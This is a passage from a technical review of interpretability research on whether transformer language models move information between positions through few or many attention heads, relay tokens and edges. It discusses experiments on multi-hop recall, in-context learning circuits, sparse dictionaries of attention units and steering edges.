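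If several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters one by one, choosing the next panel after each letter. Gandikota and colleagues located this choice at the comma after the most recent letter, in layers 20–25. Hiding the next panel from all text tokens starting at layer 20 made the model skip it in 72.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% when the hiding started at layer 25. The researchers found no small set of heads that makes the choice.

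| Information | Positions | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme in Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme word to line break | 2 of 62 | 5 |
| Option name in Laya | Name to its marker | 4 of 28 for most of the effect | No small set found |
| Location of a panel in Qwen3-VL-8B | Mainly shape word to colon | Mostly 5 of 36 | 16 |
| Choice of the next panel in Qwen3-VL-8B | Made at the comma | 6 of 36 | No small set found |

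The way researchers select heads can also change the count. Gandikota and colleagues used patching to select the 32 heads that look at a panel. Inserting a new location into these heads changed the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the top 100 heads from an earlier ranking by attention patterns. In Laya, a head's attention to the name did not correlate with the effect of removing the head (0.01), but average attention to the name over four-layer windows correlated well with the effect of blocking those windows (0.73). *Where's the Plan?* ranked its heads by attention, so it may have missed a smaller set that works equally well.

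### Which count the dispute is about

Much of the evidence for the two views is compatible because it comes from counting different things. A model could pass information between one pair of positions in a few layers, as Geva and colleagues' knockouts suggest, and still have spare heads for the same job, as GPT-2 small does.

The views do conflict about single edges, and knocking out whole windows can't settle that conflict. Backup heads can't show that information takes many routes between positions. Qwen3-VL-8B's second way of reading the letter is stronger evidence for distributed routing because it uses other positions as well as other heads.

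The most useful count also depends on the purpose. Knowing the positions and layers may be enough to suppress a behavior, because an experimenter can block all the heads together. On the full set of 951 questions, blocking Laya's marker-to-name edges in layers 14–17 reduced the shortcut from 58.8% to 14.5% without lowering accuracy on normal questions. However, the model did much worse when the options had no descriptions, since it then needed the names. Explaining how a model moves information requires knowing what each head contributes, and a head may not be the right unit for that explanation.

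### Units that don't match heads

Training doesn't require each attention head to have only one function. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, the basic units of attention don't correspond one-to-one with heads. A unit may use several heads or share a head with other units. Each unit moves one kind of information under one kind of condition, such as copying a name that followed the same title earlier in the text.

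Suppose that head 1 gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6 and "Tuesday" 0.4. Head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.4, and puts the rest on the first token, which carries nothing relevant. If head 2 writes the opposite of head 1, their contributions from "Tuesday" cancel, leaving only information from "Sally", with a strength of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Four edges carry information from these words at the level of heads, but there is only one link, from "Sally", at the level of units.

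Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such units in the combined output of all the heads in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. To link features to heads, they split each feature's direction $d_i$ into one slice per head and compared the lengths of the slices:

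$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

They then inspected the ten features most closely linked to each head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. But a head may perform only one of its roles on any given prompt. For example, it could copy names in one text and track quotation marks in another.

Evidence that one unit uses several heads comes from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a report of preliminary work at Anthropic. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features in an 18-layer model. Each feature $f$ has its own attention pattern, a mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads:

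$$A^{f}_{rc} = \sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\,A^{h}_{rc}$$

The weights $\lambda_{f,h}$ can be negative, as for head 2 in the example. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call this result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

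They also found signs that units extend across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on what the heads read in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

### Thousands of smaller heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and replaced each attention layer with thousands of smaller heads, a method they call Lorsa. Each small head writes along a single direction, with a strength that adds up what it reads from all earlier positions:

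$$z_r^{u} = \sum_{c\le r} A^{u}_{rc}\,v^{u}_{c}$$

Here $v^{u}_{c}$ is the single number that small head $u$ reads at position $c$. For each token, only the small heads with the largest values of $z$ stay active. He et al. trained the replacement to match the original layer's output as closely as possible under this limit.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
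| Dimensions of their combined output | 768 | 4,096 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Again, whether this is sparse depends on what it is compared with. In Pythia, 64 active units are about 1% of the available units and a twelfth of the number of output dimensions, but more than five times the number of original heads.

About 25% of the learned units draw on several original heads. For example, one unit predicts "you" when that word followed the same context earlier, and it draws almost equally on two heads. If the other 75% each draw mainly on one head, counting heads may often be a reasonable approximation.

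Smaller units don't always make the route simpler. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The information travels from one position to one other position, but no single head carries the whole number.

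The units are also less independent than their number suggests. In Pythia, each group of 64 units shares the same query and key weights, so there are only 96 distinct sets of these weights. Most of the units are inactive, and the replacement doesn't reproduce the original layer perfectly.

### Splitting one edge into reasons

Lorsa divides mainly what heads write. Feature-level accounts can also divide the reason why a head attends to a position. Kamath and colleagues describe the vectors at the reading and source positions as sums of features. The score for an edge is the product of a query and a key, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

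$$s_{rc} = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the reading position, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $g_j$ at the source, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad ...", which the model completes with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions also match each other. Other feature pairs contribute too, including some that reflect a general tendency to attend to names.

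A single edge can therefore contain redundancy. Suppose that the first match adds 3 to the score of "Sue" and everything else adds another 3, while 20 other tokens score 0. "Sue" gets 95% of the head's attention. Without the first match it would still get 50%, so the edge would still carry much of its information. Cutting the edge would not show that two separate contributions produce it.

The method also measures how much each head contributes to a link between features. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the text. To stop the model from repeating the name, Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that other heads otherwise start attending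 to the name as a backup. Researchers may therefore have to change many more heads than the model normally uses.

Counting heads can also distinguish cases that counting position pairs would treat as the same route. When the model judges a statement about a banana's color, one set of heads connects the color to "banana" if the statement is true, and a different set does so if it is false. Scaling the output of even one of these heads could reverse the answer.

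This analysis explains an edge's score, but not necessarily why one position receives more attention than the others. That has proved difficult to explain with simple parts. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't reproduce attention patterns well using a reasonable number of active pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. Results also got worse when He and colleagues gave their small heads fewer query and key dimensions. Information that looks simple once it arrives may therefore still depend on a complicated computation that determines which position it comes from.

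### Hidden sparsity or imposed sparsity

A defender of sparse routing can argue that heads are the wrong unit to count. If one unit uses 20 heads, removing any one of them has little effect, so the route looks distributed even though the model moves only one thing from one place to another. The comparison by Jermyn and colleagues supports this argument. Both versions of their substitute layer favored sparse solutions, but the version that could combine heads needed far fewer active features.

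But the version that could combine heads could also have assigned each feature to one head, so with ideal training it could never do worse. This means that only the size of the difference is informative.

These methods impose sparsity on their descriptions of the model. Lorsa allows exactly 64 or 128 active units per token, and Jermyn and colleagues penalize feature activity. A large enough dictionary can make almost anything look sparse. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every fact would use just one unit per answer. Retraining a model with a penalty on attention edges also imposes sparsity, but on the model itself.

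Counting units can also understate the number of routes when heads are redundant. If two heads always copy the same name, the shortest description is one unit that uses both, but each head might be sufficient without the other, which would make them two routes. The joint autoencoder for layers 4 and 10 may have needed fewer features partly because it combined redundant heads in this way.

### A test on the original model

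To distinguish hidden from imposed sparsity, an experimenter could intervene on the learned units in the original model, not only in its sparse replacement. For "Beats Music is owned by", the experimenter would first replace everything that the heads carry from "Music" to the last position with what they carry on a prompt about another company, and measure the fall $D_{\text{all}}$ in the logit of "Apple". The next step is to replace only the part that belongs to the $k$ most important units, chosen on other prompts, and calculate

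$$\rho(k) = \frac{D_k}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

where $D_k$ is the fall from replacing those units. Suppose three units account for 90% of the fall, while it takes 50 heads to do the same. If the model also keeps its answer when everything except those three units comes from the other prompt, this would be good evidence for a sparse route that heads hide.

The result should also hold for dictionaries of different sizes and for new training runs. If doubling the dictionary size halves the number of units needed, the sparsity probably comes from the dictionary. Training the same kind of dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much sparsity the method produces when there is no learned routing.

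An experimenter could test for interchangeable routes by replacing a unit's contribution in one head at a time, with the other heads held at their normal outputs, and then in all its heads together. If the parts form a single signal, as in the "Sally" example, replacing one should distort it. If they are interchangeable copies, the answer should stay the same until every copy has been replaced.

The whole procedure needs to be calibrated on small models with known routing. One model could contain three units spread over 50 heads, and another could have 50 heads that each deliver a separate fiftieth of the signal. A method that reports three units for both can't settle the question in a language model.

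## Whether information travels directly or through intermediate tokens

The last position can read a word directly or read a relay token, an intermediate token that has already gathered information about the word. Even recalling "Apple" for Beats Music involves a short relay, because "Music" has to gather information from "Beats" before the last position reads "Music".

Relays add edges that many experiments miss. If ten edges bring information to a relay token and ten others carry it on to the last position, a knockout that targets only the last position can detect at most half of these edges, and possibly none. Blocking the last position's attention to the letters in Qwen3-VL-8B had little effect because information still leaked through relays.

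### A two-step question as a graph

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, but to work it out step by step, a model first has to identify John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't mention.

We can draw the prompt as a graph in which each word is a point and each pair of positions that carries needed information is a link. The words that matter here are "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine".

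| Route | Links into "is" | Earlier links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" reads all three words | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Imagine" reads "performer", and "is" reads "Imagine" and "spouse" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Imagine" reads both other words, and "is" reads only "Imagine" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The first and third routes together | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Using "Imagine" as a relay doesn't change the total number of links, because each of the three words needs at least one link leading away from it. The relay only moves links away from the last position, where researchers look for them in most experiments. A relay token with no information of its own, such as a comma, would add a link.

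Each link can contain many edges. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 edges between any two positions. If each link uses ten of them, the relay from "performer" through "Imagine" to "is" has 20 edges but up to 10 × 10 = 100 paths, since each edge into "Imagine" can feed any edge out of it in a later layer. A chain can therefore have few edges but many alternative paths.

Biran and colleagues looked for the middle entity, here Lennon, in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They copied the vector at "Imagine" into another prompt that makes a model describe what the vector represents. When a model had answered the question correctly, this revealed the middle entity in 46–75% of cases. On average, the entity first appeared between layers 5 and 9, depending on the model, except in the 80-layer model, where it appeared at layer 27. The final answer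 appeared at "is" in 71–86% of cases, typically several layers later. This order suggests a narrow chain of positions, with one token completing the first step and another the second.

However, the middle entity was about as easy to find at "Imagine" when the model got the question wrong (41–78%), so having Lennon there isn't enough for a correct answer. At "is", the middle entity first appeared later on average than the final answer in three of the six models, the reverse of the order the chain suggests. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the chain, but "is" may sometimes obtain "Yoko Ono" without first representing Lennon.

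Biran and colleagues tested the link from "Imagine" to "is" by blocking it in windows of seven layers and by using two methods to decode what had arrived at "is". At least one of these three tests detected a transfer in 78–97% of correct cases, but this range doesn't show how often blocking alone changed the answer. Blocking this link would also do damage if the model used the direct route, because "is" has to read "Imagine" there too. Cutting the link from "performer" to "Imagine" would be more informative because it should only harm a model that uses the relay. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how the relations enter the process, and that other pathways most likely exist.

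Relaying information through an intermediate token also takes up layers, because that token has to receive the information before another can read it. Biran and colleagues think models sometimes finish the first step of a two-step question too late to complete the second. They took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts, and copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions. But they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

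*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar transition in another model, where the middle entity appears at the first relation's token and the second step seems to begin after layer 5. The relay is in a different place, which makes sense if the relation follows the entity in those prompts, because under the causal mask a relay for the first step has to come late enough to read both. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models take separate steps or encode a combined relation such as "spouse of the performer of", in which case they wouldn't need to find Lennon first.

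### Labels and instructions as relays

The idea that particular words collect information for later use became prominent with work on prompts that teach a task by example. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with example texts, each followed by a label such as "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new text to classify. They proposed that information from the examples collects at the label words in the early layers, then moves from the label words to the last position in the later layers.

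Stopping the label words from attending to anything before them in the first five layers changed the models' outputs substantially. Doing the same to random other words had little effect, as did isolating the label words in the last five layers. The comparison with other words is more convincing, because a null result in the last layers is partly guaranteed. Few layers remain in which the last position can attend to a label word, and information that a label word receives in the final layer can't reach the last position.

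The evidence for the second stage was correlational. In deep layers, the last position's attention to each label predicted the model's choice fairly well, with a score close to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Li and colleagues also compressed the examples into precalculated "anchor" vectors with only a small loss in performance. This comes closer to showing that a few relay positions are sufficient, but it doesn't show how many edges carry information into them.

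*Instruction Anchor* found that instruction tokens can also act as relays. In its prompts, an image and a text support different answers, and the instruction specifies which of the two to use. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the generated tokens' attention to the image or the text made little difference, but blocking the instruction tokens' attention to them shifted the models strongly towards the answer from the wrong source. By the deep layers, the answer favored at the instruction tokens matched the final answer in more than 95% of the successful cases.

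The relay seems to consist of the words that specify the source, rather than any instruction that comes just before the answer. The prompts also contained a formatting instruction, such as "Answer the question with a single word", in the same part of the text, and blocking its attention to the image or the text had minimal effect.

This favors a narrow chain when counted by relay positions. A minority of heads also do much of the selecting between sources. Switching off the outputs of 40 heads (about 5% of the total) at the instruction tokens made Qwen2.5-VL-7B stop following the instruction in around 60% of the cases where it was supposed to use the text. Switching off random heads had little effect. But the researchers chose the 40 heads for how much they favor the right source, not for bringing in information from the image or the text. The earlier stage that brings in this information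 may be much broader, since *Instruction Anchor* finds that shallow layers pass on information from both sources without selecting between them.

### Examples that inform one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether relays are sufficient for learning from examples. They gave Gemma-2 2B five tasks, including naming a country's capital and giving a verb's past tense. They represented the prompt as a graph, with each example's input and output as separate nodes. To cut a link, they replaced the information one node receives from another, across all heads and layers, with what it would receive on a prompt of random words.

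In the simplest relay, each example's output reads its own input, and the last position reads all the outputs and the new input. With ten examples, the relay has 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 links. With this relay, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on country capitals and on capitalising words.

Those two tasks also needed links between examples. For country capitals, Bakalova and colleagues let each input read the previous input and each output read the previous output, for 40 links in total. For capitalisation, each output had to read all earlier outputs. At ten examples, the chosen circuits recovered at least 90% of normal accuracy on every task. Even 40 links are less than 5% of the graph's 861 possible pairs, counting separators, so the chain of positions is fairly narrow. The experiment can't show how narrow each link is because it keeps all of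 the link's heads.

Information travelled through more links when the examples were ambiguous. "Put" has the same present and past form, so an example with "put" could show either copying or the past tense. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still reached 95% accuracy, while the simple relay fell to 56%. Adding the links between neighbouring examples raised this to 68%, and reaching 90% required a much larger set, including links through the separators. The model's representations of the clear examples apparently had to include information from the ambiguous ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when Bakalova and colleagues supplied the last position with representations of the clear examples from a prompt that had no ambiguous ones.

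*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) counts heads as well as positions. Qwen3-4B and two other models were given sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The label tokens are again the relays. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers bring the class of each sentence to its label, and about 90 heads in the upper layers read the labels from the last position. With twelve examples, those 90 heads have about 1,080 edges to the labels. Half of these edges go to labels of the wrong class, which leaves about 540 to labels of the correct class.

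None of these 90 reader heads is essential on its own. Gao and Gao measured the gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong labels in nats, where one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Removing any one reader head reduced the gap by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74 nats. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers did not reduce the gap.

A few strong readers couldn't replace the others either. In the intact model, doubling the output of three strong readers raised the difference by 0.40 nats for one kind of label. Gao and Gao then removed 17 other readers, which lowered the difference by 0.89 nats. Even quadrupling the output of the same three recovered only about half of that loss, so the 17 seem to supply something that the three lack. This is the clearest evidence here for a broad chain, with only twelve relay tokens but hundreds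 of edges leading out of them.

Part of that chain is concentrated in a few groups of heads. Models like Qwen3-4B divide heads into groups that share keys and values, and three of the 72 groups in the main reading layers carried about half of the information about which label was which. By contrast, none of the heads that bring in the sentence's class carried more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of the main ones did no more damage than removing six random heads.

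### Edges that steer other edges

The two stages in Gao and Gao's account move different kinds of information. An edge can influence the answer by changing the attention weight of another edge, without carrying any part of the answer itself.

Gao and Gao separated these roles by patching the label tokens' keys and values. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values in the main reading layers accounted for 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, the keys accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87-nat change. The sentence's class helps determine which label the last position reads, and the label supplies the answer. The edges from sentence to label are therefore steering edges, similar in role to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which direct the name movers away from "John".

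He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, examined steering in one of the simplest possible tasks, repeating a name from the prompt. They placed 100 famous names in five templates and tested Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Template | Statement that contains the name |
|---|---|
| Direct fact | The person's name is Einstein |
| Visitor register | A visitor signed with the name Einstein |
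| Friend | Einstein is my friend |
| Name badge | The name on the badge is Einstein |
| Person in a list | Among apple, mouse, Einstein and flute, one item is a person's name |

Each prompt then asks for the name. In the main experiment, the other words in the prompt couldn't attend to the name, but the last position could still attend to every word, including the name. He, Liu and colleagues set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so the blocking itself didn't redistribute attention.

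If the last position simply copied the name, this should not have made the outputs worse. But almost half of them identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In the friend and list templates, many outputs were wrong names or not names at all. For example, the model output "Mouse" when it should have named the person in a list with "Nobel".

In those two templates, the last position's attention to the name also fell sharply in the late layers. He, Liu and colleagues then restored this attention to its original level in every head, while still blocking the other words from attending to the name. Almost all outputs again identified the right person, though not always with the exact name. The restored edges carried the same information as before, so the earlier failures were mostly due to the drop in attention.

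Because of the causal mask, words after the name can't change the vector at the name, so its key and value were the same as before. Attention to the name must have fallen because the last position formed a different query, because the keys of other words scored higher, or both. The list template suggests what the other words normally contribute. They contain the request for a person, and they may need to attend to the items before the last position can select the one to copy.

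In the other three templates, attention to the name changed little or not at all, although the model often gave a different version of the name. The other words must contribute something else in these templates, perhaps a signal to repeat the exact wording. But He, Liu and colleagues tracked only the strongest head in each layer, so they may have missed a drop in attention from weaker heads.

He, Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment to test whether the other words store the name. They stopped the last position from attending to the name but let the other words attend to it. Nearly all answers were then wrong names or not names, so in these templates the name itself seems to travel directly to the last position.

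They report an exception when a suitable description follows the name, as in "Einstein, a physicist". The model then gave the right name more often, although most answers were still wrong. An unsuitable description or "a human" barely helped. They conclude that a suitable description can store the name, but guessing could produce the same pattern. "A physicist" makes "Einstein" an obvious guess, while "a human" gives no hint and an unsuitable profession suggests someone else. Running the prompts with the description but no name would show how often the model guesses correctly.

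Only late layers are needed to deliver the name. He, Liu and colleagues allowed access to the name in just one window of layers and again hid it from the other words. The model never produced the right person when the window was in its first half, but almost always did with some 12-layer windows in its second half. This result makes the direct route look more self-sufficient than it is, because the researchers had already excluded prompts on which hiding the name from the other words led to a wrong name.

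The steering signal seems to have alternative routes through different layers. For the friend and list templates, the researchers restored the other words' attention to the name in only two layers at a time. Restoring layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 was enough to bring back many of the exact answers, and layers 5–6 helped most consistently.

It may also need many edges. About 20 tokens lie between the name and the end of the friend prompt, so restoring two layers of 32 heads reopens roughly 1,280 edges to a one-token name. He, Liu and colleagues didn't test smaller subsets, and most of these edges may be irrelevant. Their results favor a direct route for the name and possibly one through many edges for the signals that make the model read it.

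Steering edges complicate the sparse-routing view because they are necessary even though the name never passes through them. Counting only the edges that carry the name could give a very small set that fails when all other edges are cut. Direct logit attribution would miss the steering edges.

### A chain of single edges

A small model trained in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a chain with one edge per step. It has six layers with one head each and finds paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections as parent-child pairs, then gives a goal and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal.

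In the first layer, each child's token attends to its parent's token, and the last position attends to the goal. In every later layer, the last position attends to the token for the node it has reached and copies that node's parent from it. Climbing four levels therefore takes nine edges: four that bring the parents to the last position, four first-layer edges that stored those parents in the tokens it attends to, and one for the goal. Counting edges this way makes sense because each head puts nearly all its attention on a single token.

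Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same point at the relevant level. The model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps, as expected if the head passes on only that point. But a model with one head per layer can't divide a step among heads, so this result doesn't show whether a larger model would use single edges.

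Even this model uses more routes when a path is too long to climb in six layers. It then also climbs from other points in the tree, using the positions of commas and other tokens that have no further use, and the last position joins these partial paths to its own. Replacing the information stored at these positions made no difference on paths of up to four steps and hardly any at five, but it made performance considerably worse on longer paths.
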